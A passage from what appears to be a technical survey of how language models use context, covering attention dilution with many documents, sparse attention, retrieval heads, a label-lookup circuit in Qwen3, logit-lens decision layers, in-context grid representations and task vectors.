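Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a set of documents and identify the one that answers a question. The model processes each document separately, with its own position count, and the question always starts at position 300. The distances between positions therefore stay within the range used in training, however many documents there are, which rules out the problem with masking.

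The model named the right document for 95.8% of web search questions when the prompt held 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens), but for only 0.2% when it held 10,000 (about a million tokens). To see why, the researchers separated the right document's contribution to one layer's attention output from the rest. The output shrank by only 36%, so the layer still passed on a strong signal, but the right document's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01 and almost all of the signal came from the wrong documents.

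Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to about 17%. Letting the upper layers read only the 256 highest-scoring documents raised it to 18.8%. With a learned constant in the softmax denominator, accuracy was only 2.5%, because the constant lowers the weight on all documents by the same factor and so can't restore the right document's advantage.

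These figures are low partly because the task also became harder. The full collection holds 24 misleading documents per question, chosen to resemble the right one, while the smallest holds about one for every four questions. A conventional search model, which compares one vector per document with a vector for the question, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, although it has no softmax over the collection. So most of the language model's decline would have occurred without dilution, which accounts for roughly the last 20 points. On another dataset, HotpotQA, dilution caused much more of the decline. The language model scored 0.5% at 10,000 documents, but 56.8% with sharpening and 78.5% with the shortlist, close to the search model's 79.5%.

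Google's Gemini-3-flash, tested on the web questions without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. Its attention weights aren't public, and since the search model did only slightly better, Gemini's decline may not involve dilution either.

### When attention is selective

Sparse attention limits dilution directly, but parts of the prompt then compete to be selected for reading. Hu and colleagues compared four designs with the same size, training length and shortened rotary encoding. Native Sparse Attention and HiLS each read a fixed number of text blocks, DashAttention reads a variable number, and the fourth design uses full attention without sharpening.

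| Design | Change in attention spread, 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | Evidence ranked first at 64,000 | One item found at 32,000 | One item found at 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2.64 | – | 75% | 0% |
| DashAttention | 1.38 | 1% | 13% | 0% |
| Native Sparse Attention | 0.31 | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| HiLS | 0.20 | 98% | 100% | 99% |

The second column gives the change in entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens have equal weight. Native Sparse Attention kept its attention nearly as concentrated as HiLS did, but it failed at a fraction of the length because it usually concentrated on the wrong blocks. A stable attention spread is therefore not enough for a model to find the evidence.

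Including the right block isn't always enough either. With no position encoding, HiLS placed the evidence among its top eight blocks more than 90% of the time at 64,000 tokens. But when the text contained several similar items, it ranked the right one first in only 27.5% of cases, and accuracy fell to zero by 128,000 tokens. The models are small and the tests synthetic, so the ranking of the designs may not hold for larger models.

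### Where in the context the evidence stands

Accuracy also depends on where the relevant text is in the prompt. Rizwan and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Nelson Liu and others found that models used information at the beginning and end of a context well but missed more of it in the middle. Researchers call this U-shaped pattern "lost in the middle." Pei and colleagues attribute it to both the position encoding, which can weaken attention over long distances, and patterns in the training data.

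In a causal model, early tokens also have more routes to the last position, because more positions can attend to them and pass their content on. This may partly offset the weaker direct attention to the beginning of the prompt.

The attention sink doesn't seem to cause the uneven use of evidence across the prompt. In the small models of Rizwan and colleagues, the two varied independently. The position effect also reversed with length in the ungated model, which did better with early evidence at 96 tokens and with late evidence at 768. But the result is weak, because these models barely beat a strategy of returning any code that appears in the text.

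Position can't explain the main findings on length and content. Du and colleagues saw performance drop even with the information at either end of the context, where models usually do best. Liu placed the evidence at random depths, and attention share remained the better predictor when he compared trials with the same length and depth.

Training longer on short texts may also make a model worse at using long ones. Hu and colleagues tested a version of HiLS without position encoding after 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. Between the two tests, its average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000. Over the same period, probes became better at reading a token's absolute position from the hidden states. The model had apparently come to rely on positions that it knew only from short texts. In the version with the shortened rotary encoding, the probes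 barely improved, and the model kept working at 512,000 tokens. This evidence is a correlation across a few small models.

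## At which layers does the prompt do its work?

A prompt affects an answer in several steps, which may happen in different layers and can also happen at different positions. Attention heads take in information from the context, the model combines it with the question, and layers near the output turn the result into logits. A method that locates one step may miss the others.

### How a model looks up a label

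The most detailed account, Gao and Gao's *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), covers a small task. They gave models up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label, then a new sentence and an arrow. For example, if every complaint is labeled "bar" and every compliment "foo", the right label for a new complaint is "bar". Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, whose 36 layers they number from 0 to 35. They scored each prompt by its margin, the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the right label is as the wrong one. At a margin of 1, the right label is about 2.7 times as likely.

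About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 first attend from each label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class, such as "complaint", to the label's state. To find out how later positions use this state, Gao and Gao patched activations between prompts that differed in one respect. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt changed the margin by −7.18, and the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of this effect. In prompts with six examples, replacing one example's sentence with one of the other class changed the margin by −2.87, of which the keys at the label tokens in the same layers carried −2.35. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. The keys thus hold the class, which determines whether a head attends to a label, and the values hold the label that the head copies.

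The model combines this information with the new sentence at the final arrow. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, carry about 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. Nearly all of their effect disappears if the queries in layers 24 to 35 keep their original values, so the comparison takes place in these queries.

About ninety heads, mainly in layers 21 to 29, attend from the arrow to labels with a matching class and copy them. Gao and Gao call these heads readers. Replacing the outputs of twenty readers with their averages lowered the margin by 0.74, while doing the same to twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. No single reader accounted for more than 0.09.

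### From the readers to the answer

Gao and Gao tested what happens to the readers' output by running a prompt and replacing the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs from a second prompt, in which one example's sentence belonged to the other class. They then repeated the run while holding the inputs of all attention heads in layers 30 to 35 at their original values, and again while also holding the inputs of the MLPs in those layers. If holding a component's inputs fixed shrinks the effect, some of the effect normally passes through that component.

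| Change in Qwen3-4B-Base | Margin, rare-word labels | Margin, symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole second prompt | −1.80 | −0.95 |
| Twenty readers' outputs only | −1.08 | −0.54 |
| Same, late attention held | −0.81 | −0.35 |
| Same, late attention and late MLPs held | −0.39 | −0.19 |

The twenty readers account for nearly 60% of the difference between the two prompts. With rare-word labels such as "zorp", 25% of the readers' effect passes through late attention heads, 39% passes through late MLPs, and 36% reaches the logits without passing through either. With symbol labels such as "foo", the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. The paper's summary figure of about 40% for the MLPs therefore fits only the rare-word labels.

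The split also depends on the order in which components are held. Attention is held first, so an effect that passes through a late head and then a late MLP counts towards attention. The direct path is direct only from layer 30 upwards, because the readers can still affect other components in layers 21 to 29.

Adding up what each component writes to the logits would place nearly all of the prompt's effect in the last six layers, but the patching shows that much of it starts earlier. On prompts with twelve examples, the average margin was 0.68. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed only 0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. Each contribution is assigned to the last component that writes it, even if that component only passes on what an earlier one computed.

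The role of the late MLPs is unclear. They pass on part of the readers' effect in the holding experiment, but they oppose the change when the correct class flips in the twelve-example prompts. The two experiments used different prompts, which may explain the difference.

The task needs many readers partly because each adds little to the margin. No head directly contributes more than 0.2, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads if it comes from direct contributions. Some readers also seem to carry information that others lack. With rare-word labels, disabling seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only about half of the loss.

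### An early signal that controls later reading

Whether the readers retrieve anything also depends on much lower layers. The model picks the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% of the time with six. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels by attending from each label to earlier copies of it. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then gather the result at the final arrow, where it forms a direction that Gao and Gao call the gate.

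The gate mainly lowers the readers' attention scores for the first token, which serves as their attention sink. When no label repeats, one of the strongest readers puts 91% of its attention on that token. With the sixteen early heads disabled, adding the gate direction at layer 23 cut this share to 37% and raised the margin to 0.58 above its value in the untouched model. Removing the direction from the queries of twenty readers removed about a quarter of the gain, so most of the gate's effect comes through other components.

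Another group of about two dozen heads, in layers 22 to 34, pushes the model's output away from the most recent label. Disabling them raised the margin by 1.39 but made the model favor whichever label came last.

More examples don't necessarily increase a reader head's total attention to the matching ones. One head gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine. A formula fitted on prompts with twelve examples overestimated the attention to matching labels for more than 90% of heads on prompts with eighteen. The circuit may work differently in prompts with hundreds of examples, which Gao and Gao didn't test. Their account also covers only two-class tasks with short sentences, in models of at most 8 billion parameters, and not instruction following.

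### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that fetch a particular fact from a long text. They hid a sentence in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if, while the model was producing that token, the head's strongest attention was on the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies.

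Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. When Wu and colleagues disabled the top 50, retrieval scores fell below 50 out of 100 in every model they tested, while disabling random heads did much less damage. The models often recovered part of the sentence when only the strongest heads were disabled, but made up an answer when more were. When an intact model made something up, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, so it had already failed at the reading step.

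Disabling the heads also hurt written-out reasoning, which requires the model to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps. Disabling them had little effect when the model answered directly from knowledge in its weights.

The score misses heads that attend to one token and make the model more likely to produce a different one. Suppose a text mentions that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who has been to Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write information that makes "Yuki" more likely, but the score wouldn't count it.

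### Heads that retrieve without copying

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score what a head writes as well as where it attends. For a head at position $t$, the contribution from an earlier position $s$ is

$$\phi(s) = w(t,s)\;u^{\top} O\,v(s)$$

Here $w(t,s)$ and $v(s)$ are the attention weight and the value, $O$ turns the value into the head's output, and $u$ is the row of the output matrix for the correct answer token. A head can attend strongly to the evidence and still score near zero if its output doesn't point towards the answer. To remove contributions that have nothing to do with the evidence, the method compares the evidence positions $E$ with the rest of the $N$ positions, rescaled to the same length:

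$$\text{score} = \sum_{s\in E}\phi(s) - \frac{|E|}{N-|E|}\sum_{s\notin E}\phi(s)$$

The final score averages this over many answers. Gema and colleagues tested it on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the evidence, with contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0, while disabling the top 50 by the older score lowered it to 0.292. Without the highest-scoring heads, the model could still recall facts from its weights and do simple arithmetic, so those heads aren't just generally important. As another control, the researchers disabled heads that supported the right answer mainly from outside the evidence, which did little harm.

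Part of the improvement comes from comparing evidence with other text. When the researchers kept that comparison but scored attention weights alone, disabling the top 50 heads lowered the overlap to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, this attention-only score did better than the full score, which also includes what a head writes. Disabling the top 20 heads left an overlap of 0.118 with the attention-only score and 0.369 with the full score. Across six models, the full score was more consistent, though not better in each one. The selected heads also matter for ordinary copying, which got worse in five of the six models when those heads were disabled.

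The highest-scoring heads tend to be in late layers, especially in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B. This is partly to be expected, because the scoring formula assumes that a head's output goes straight to the logits. In Qwen3-4B, about two thirds of the readers' effect reached the logits only through layers 30 to 35, and a direct score would miss that part. Activation patching also placed the top ten heads in upper layers in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but only two of those heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the score's top ten. The scoring method is therefore more reliable for finding a group of heads to disable together than for ranking individual heads.

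### When the answer takes shape

Retrieval heads show where information leaves the context. To find out when it becomes a prediction, Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, used 144 questions such as what month comes four months after May. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At each layer, they calculated the average state at the token for each starting month and added the difference between two months to one prompt:

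$$V_\ell(\text{May}\to\text{June}) = \overline{h_\ell(\text{June})} - \overline{h_\ell(\text{May})}$$

They then measured whether the model's preference moved towards the answer for the new month. In a separate test, they changed the state at the last token, using averages over prompts with the same predicted answer.

Changing the starting month worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the last token worked in roughly the last third. Changing the token for the number of months also worked only in the earlier layers, so the result doesn't depend on the changed token being a month. Attention has probably moved the relevant information to the last position by the later layers, as in the invented Dallas example.

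The failure of the last-token changes in early layers is weaker evidence, because the researchers built those changes from the average state for each predicted answer, and these averages differ little before the model has computed the answer. The early last-token state could still contribute to the computation in ways that the averages don't capture.

Haim and McNamee also changed the direction of a state while keeping its length. This still worked at the last token in late layers, but not at the input tokens in any layer. Changing only the length never worked. The results at the last token make sense, since the direction of the final state determines the order of the logits. The failure at the input tokens is puzzling. In the first layers, the state at a month's token holds little besides the identity of the month, so giving it another month's direction should have nearly the same effect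 as changing the word. The three models are similar in size and the task is very regular, so the two-thirds boundary may not hold for other models or tasks.

### When a multiple-choice answer settles

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) used the logit lens to rank the answer letters A to D at every layer, on 100 questions from each of four datasets. It defines the decision layer as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most. The table shows the decision layer's usual position and the lens's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

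| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The layer was the same across datasets, except that it moved to 23 in Llama and 33 in Granite on the graduate-level SuperGPQA questions. Changing the number of options from three to five didn't move it in Qwen or Llama, the two models tested. Fine-tuning didn't move it either, except that it brought Llama's layer on SuperGPQA back to 18.

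"Hard decision" describes Qwen much better than the other models, whose accuracy keeps rising after the decision layer. The definition guarantees that every model has such a layer, because some layer must show the largest improvement. The logit lens can also read an answer only once it is in the format of the output vocabulary, so Qwen may have chosen an option earlier and converted it to a letter at layer 25. Its results with Roman numerals are consistent with this. On QASC, a set of science questions, accuracy after layer 25 was 70% with letters but only 57% with Roman numerals, and the Roman numeral accuracy reached 77% by the end. The study didn't intervene on the model's internal states, so its results can't show whether layer 25 chooses the answer or only makes it readable.

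### Locating the evidence and still getting it wrong

A probe can locate the relevant information from a model's internal state even when the model answers incorrectly. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models either 100 random key-value pairs or 30 documents, one of which answered a question. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the relevant item's position from the state at the last token. For the key-value pairs, the best probe was almost perfect even when the model gave the wrong value. For the documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model at every position of the relevant document.

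In the key-value task, probe accuracy rose through the early layers and became perfect at layer 13. Evidence in the middle of the context took more layers to become readable by the probe. Across prompts with more documents, the model answered less accurately when the evidence was at positions where probe accuracy peaked at a later layer.

The researchers call this "know but don't tell", but the probe and the model are less directly comparable than the phrase suggests, because the probe only has to choose among a fixed set of positions, while the model has to produce the content found there. The last-token state could contain information about the position but not the answer, or later layers might not use that information. The link between late peaks and errors is also only a correlation, and harder positions could cause both.

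The work on retrieval heads suggests that the process can fail when the relevant heads attend to the first token instead of the evidence. In the label task, a failure occurs at an earlier step. Models can't learn some rules from examples, such as whether a word has an even number of letters. When Gao and Gao added the missing class to the label tokens' states by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the later steps could evidently use the information once it was there. Neither study tested whether the same failures explain the probe results.

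*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026), a later study by some of the same group, examined how training changes the use of context. Qwen3 models fine-tuned alongside relevant documents became better at using supporting documents, but worse when the documents were missing or misleading. They also attended more to documents, mostly in the middle layers. The attention measurement doesn't show what caused the change in answers, but a separate experiment gives stronger evidence. Training only the attention parts made models more dependent on the documents, while training only the MLPs made them more accurate without documents. Uzunoglu and colleagues didn't test whether such training narrows the gap between probes and answers.

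In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that middle-layer states gave better results than last-layer states on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use a model's states as summaries of a text. This is evidence that middle layers are rich in information, but, as with probes, it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

### Why the largest change can come after the reading

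In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026), the effect of a prompt grows almost steadily with depth. The study compared models' internal states at the last token when the same texts or images were paired with two different instructions, such as identifying the topic or the emotion of a story. The normalized squared distance between the states rose from 0.0001–0.01 in early layers to 0.1–1 near the top. The evidence that models read context in the middle layers comes from measuring something different, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

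If $d_\ell$ is the difference between the two last-token states after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream under each instruction, then

$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1} + \big(F_\ell^{\,B} - F_\ell^{\,A}\big)$$

Suppose that the heads stop attending to the instruction after layer 10. The term in brackets still isn't zero, because the later layers receive different states and produce different outputs. If the difference has length 1 after layer 10, and each later layer lengthens it by 10% in the same direction, its length reaches 6.7 after layer 30. The squared distance is then 45 times as large as it was after layer 10, although the heads have taken no new information from the instruction.

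The measurement also covers only the last position, so it misses earlier steps at other tokens. In the label task, heads add the class to earlier label tokens from layer 10 onwards, well before most reader heads bring the result to the final arrow. Near the output, two instructions that call for different words must also produce different logits, so their final states must differ. The difference could therefore grow with depth whether heads read the instruction in early layers, late layers or both. Blocking attention to the instruction from a chosen layer upwards would help to distinguish these cases.

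In an experiment with a different aim, Cheng and Kriegeskorte took the last-token state under one instruction, transformed it to resemble the state under a second instruction, and let the model continue. Adding the same list of numbers to every state was enough to move the output towards the second instruction. An affine map, which can also mix the numbers in each state, nearly reproduced how the states were arranged relative to one another. A simple change at one layer can therefore produce much of an instruction's effect on later computation. The experiment doesn't identify the layer where the effect began, and it didn't cover worked examples or long contexts.

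### Differences between models

The layers where each step happens vary between models, even for the same task. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the readers are in layers 14 to 27. Gao and Gao found that twenty of them carried about half of the difference between prompts. Holding the inputs of layers 22 to 27 fixed didn't reduce their effect, so the readers seem to affect the logits without going through a separate group of late layers. In SmolLM3-3B, twenty readers carried the whole difference. With rare-word labels, about 37% of their effect bypassed the late layers, much as in Qwen.

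The early signal for repeated labels also varies between models. When no label repeated, Llama still produced one of the labels in 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. Disabling the heads that detect repeats shifted the gate in the expected direction in all three models, but changed the answers as predicted only in Qwen.

Findings about particular heads generalize better within a model family than across families. Wu and colleagues found that heads' retrieval scores in base models had correlations above 0.8 with those in their fine-tuned or extended versions, but below 0.1 with those in other families. The heads that Gao and Gao identified in Qwen3-4B-Base still carried out the lookup in the instruction-tuned version. The five strongest readers also had the same layer and head numbers in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which both have 36 layers.

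## How do representations change as examples and patterns accumulate?

In the label task, one matching example can be enough for the right answer, but some prompts contain a pattern that only emerges over hundreds of tokens. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such a pattern in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a long sequence of words by a random walk over the grid, moving one step up, down, left or right at a time, and gave it to Llama-3.1-8B to continue. The prompt never mentions the grid. Any neighbour of the last word is a correct continuation, and the words' usual meanings don't help to predict it.

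At each layer, the researchers averaged each word's states over the most recent 50 tokens to get one point per word. They plotted these along the two directions in which the points varied most (the first two principal components). As the context grew, the points at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid, which was wider in the middle, where the walk passes more often.

Lower layers keep more of the words' ordinary meanings. In a version with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but nearly opposite each other around layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. When the words were days of the week in a shuffled order, the usual circle of weekdays remained in the first two principal components, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted the new order well. The directions along which the states vary most therefore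 do not always match the model's answers.

### Measuring the match with the grid

Park and colleagues measure the match with Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the states of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. Suppose three words stand in a row, with the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their states. The squared distances add up to 2 between neighbours and 6 between all pairs, a ratio of 1/3. If the states are 0, 2 and 1, the ratio rises to 5/6. The energy alone would also fall if all the states moved towards a single point, so the researchers repeated the measurement with states rescaled to a fixed spread, and the curves were noisier but similar.

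Accuracy was the total probability that the model gave to valid neighbours. It rose slowly at first and then, beyond a certain context length, much faster. Larger grids needed more context to reach this turning point. In all five models tested, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the steep rise. This order fits the idea that the model needs the grid arrangement to make good predictions, but the arrangement and the accuracy could also both depend on some other process.

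Simple memory is one candidate. If a model could name a neighbour of any word it had already seen, its accuracy after $l$ tokens with $n$ words would be about

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

or 87% after 50 tokens with 25 words. The measured curve had a different shape, and requiring two sightings of each word didn't make the formula fit either. This rules out perfect memory after one or two sightings. It doesn't rule out induction heads that need many repetitions to copy reliably.

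Park and colleagues suggest that the model in effect minimises the energy as it reads. They prove that if the states minimised this energy without collapsing to a point, their first two principal components would match the coordinates given by a standard method of drawing the graph. The measured components came close, with cosine similarities of about 0.95 for the grid and 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice. The drawing therefore describes the arrangement of the states well, but many different computations could produce that arrangement.

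### Does the model use the grid?

Park and colleagues tested whether the arrangement affects the output by changing the state of the last word in the walk. They set its first two or three principal components to the average values for another word, the target, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target.

| Change to the last word's state | Ring | Grid |
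|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 61% | 57% |
| Three components moved | 77% | 68% |
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |

Altering the geometry changed the output, but a word's coordinates on the grid also identify the word. The change may have worked by making the last word resemble the target, so that attention heads could look up the target's neighbours in the context. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses distances on the map, and Park and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

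In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the arrangement for anything besides continuing the walk. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B in two conditions. In the first, the walk was in the model's own unfinished reply, so the model could continue it directly. In the second, the walk was in the user's message, and several formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first condition but struggled in the second, even with 1,500 tokens of context. The states matched the grid about equally well in both conditions.

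So a good match with the grid doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Induction heads might explain the difference between the two conditions. In the first, the current token is a grid word with many earlier occurrences to match. In the second, the current token is a formatting marker that never occurred in the walk, so the model must first retrieve the last word. Lepori and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

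In a second task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right for both one-step and two-step rules. Picking a random neighbour seen in the walk would get 33% on one-step rules. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of the walk, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The words' states also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025, did better when the words stood on a line but failed on grids. Lepori and colleagues didn't test their successors.

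They call the learned arrangement "largely inert". They compared prompts without changing any of the model's internal states, so their evidence can't show how much the arrangement contributes when the model does succeed. Their evidence is compatible with the experiment by Park and colleagues, who changed the last word of a walk that the model was about to continue directly.

### Straighter paths through the layers

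*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked representations at different depths of Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, as a walk on a six-by-six grid grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. In plots for the instruction-tuned version, the states at layer 2 stayed the same as the context grew, while those at layers 22 and 44 reorganised. The layer 44 states came closest to the grid at 1,024 tokens.

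Their main measurements use the base version and compare the curvature of the path through successive states at different layers. If $\bar\theta_\ell$ is the average angle between one step and the next at layer $\ell$, the straightening is

$$S_\ell = \bar\theta_0 - \bar\theta_\ell$$

where layer 0 is the model's first layer. Suppose that three successive tokens have the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) at the first layer. The path turns by 90 degrees. If their states at layer 20 are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), it turns by only 45 degrees, so the straightening is 45 degrees. (For unrelated states in a space with many dimensions, the typical angle is 120 degrees. The middle state enters the first step with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, which makes the two steps point partly in opposite directions.)

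On ordinary prose, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25. Shuffling the words made it much weaker. One hypothesis is that straighter paths help the model predict the next token.

For the grid, Hosseini and colleagues inserted five-word test walks that were possible on the grid but shared no four-word stretch with the rest of the context. Late in a long context, the model gave neighbours higher logits and other words lower ones, and the path through the test walk was straighter than early in the context. When the same five words had already appeared once, the path was no straighter than for a new walk, and the logits hardly differed. Copying whole sequences therefore can't explain the result, but copying from pairs still could, because nearly every pair of neighbours must have appeared several times over a thousand steps.

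A harder version of the task addressed this. Each of 16 grid points had four words, and the walk showed one at random on each visit. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring points out of the context. The model still favoured these unseen continuations, though less strongly than ones it had seen, and the path again became straighter. Copying pairs of words can't account for this. However, the four words at each point came from one category, such as food or animals, so the model could use what it had learned in training to group them.

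Straightening correlated at 0.99 with the logits for neighbouring words across context lengths. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the correlation uses averages at only five context lengths, and any two quantities that rise steadily with length would correlate highly. Hosseini and colleagues made no interventions, so we don't know whether a straighter path improves the predictions or only occurs alongside better ones.

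The path through a test walk also varied along fewer directions in a long context. Lubana and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they compared states at the same position across many texts, whereas this measurement covers seven successive tokens in one text. The two findings are compatible because the path within each text can become simpler while the paths in different texts spread further apart.

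### Worked examples and riddles

Straightening was much less consistent when the context consisted of separate examples. Hosseini and colleagues gave the model eight questions with answers, such as "Q: Latvia" and "A: Riga", followed by a new question. They measured straightening separately in the question, the formatting before the answer, and the answer, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They also compared five-option riddles with and without eight solved riddles before them.

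| Part of the prompt | Countries and capitals, with more examples | Riddles, with eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Less straight after the first example, then stable | No clear change |
| Formatting or answer options | Straighter | Straighter |
| Answer | No clear change | Less straight |

Results were broadly similar for tasks such as counting colours among animals. When the task was to choose the last of five words, the paths through the formatting and the answer changed in one direction over the first examples, then in the opposite direction.

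The path became straighter mainly where the text followed a fixed template. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for using context and that only some of them straighten the path. The results are evidence against treating straightening as a general sign that a model has learned from its context. They are weaker evidence for several mechanisms, because a single mechanism could produce different geometry in a continuous walk and in a short answer. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to disable the same heads in both kinds of task. The study also covers only one model family.

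### Task vectors and function vectors

Research on worked examples had already produced stronger evidence by changing a model's internal states directly. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods. Hendel and colleagues (2023) ran a prompt with several worked examples and saved a middle-layer state at the last token before the answer. They then ran a prompt with a new question and no examples, replacing the state at the same place with the saved one. The model often performed the task from the examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers call the saved state a task vector. At about the same time, Todd and colleagues developed function vectors, which combine the outputs of several attention heads. Researchers add these vectors to a state instead of overwriting it.

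Both methods are interventions, so they show that the state can cause the model to perform the task. Their results seemed to suggest that the model builds up a summary of the task and keeps it as examples accumulate. Li and colleagues tested this idea on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3.

Task vectors worked better when they came from prompts with more examples, up to 32. Their performance rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy on those prompts, so a single state can combine evidence from many examples. In the Gemma models, the vectors also tended to vary less and become shorter as examples accumulated, but the reverse happened in some Qwen3 models, so neither trend is a general sign of learning.

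Two of the 14 simple tasks, which required counting the colours or fruits in a list, were exceptions. On these, task vectors from 32 examples recovered less than half of the model's normal accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate steps that a single state can't hold or a single transplant can't restart.

### Task information that forms just before the answer

Li and colleagues then transplanted states from other tokens in the repeated template, such as "Q", "A" and the line break between question and answer. For most tasks, this had almost no effect. Only the colon directly before the answer reliably carried a usable task vector, even when they added examples. Yet a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens once the prompt contained at least one full example. The probe could have relied on differences in vocabulary between tasks,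 but its accuracy stayed high on a subset of tasks with a shared vocabulary.

The model therefore carries some information about the task throughout the examples, but only puts it into a form that can produce the answer when it has to output one. This fits the label task, where the readers fetch the labels at the final arrow, so the tokens in between don't have to hold a complete summary.

The distinction isn't absolute. A state transplanted from "Q" to the "Q" of another prompt can affect the answer only if later positions use it, so the state may still contain the necessary information even if the transplant fails. Li and colleagues partly restored the task by moving the state from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer.

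A single vector may also cover only part of a longer task. Some vectors worked for the whole answer when the task repeated one operation on several words. When each word required a different operation, the vector usually produced only the first result. Vectors for later operations formed at the commas between the results, but transplanting the states at the commas alone didn't fully restore those operations. The information was apparently spread over the colon and the commas. These experiments changed one token and one layer at a time, so they could easily miss a task representation that spans several layers.

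### How examples narrow the candidate answers

A model also learns from examples which words are possible answers. In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama-3-8B, using tasks with two, four or six labels. They applied the logit lens at each layer and calculated the effective number of tokens that were still candidates, which would be 2 if two tokens shared all the probability equally.

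The probability stayed spread over many tokens without examples, while adding examples concentrated it on the labels, but only in the later layers. A probe could distinguish the classes in the early to middle layers, well before the states aligned with the label words. As with the multiple-choice questions, the late narrowing may show only when the choice becomes detectable with the logit lens, rather than when the model computes it.

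Choraria and colleagues propose that the examples first limit the search to the labels and that the question then selects one. To test this, they took the difference between the states with and without examples, and averaged it over many questions. They added this average, $\bar c$, to the state $q$ for a question without examples, and scored each token by

$$r_\mu = u_\mu\cdot q + \lambda\,u_\mu\cdot\bar c$$

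Here $u_\mu$ is the row of the output matrix for token $\mu$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the examples. On a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the formula reached about 86% accuracy with the best choice of layers and $\lambda$, compared with about 95% for the model itself with examples in the prompt. The formula recovered less of the model's performance on the tasks with more labels.

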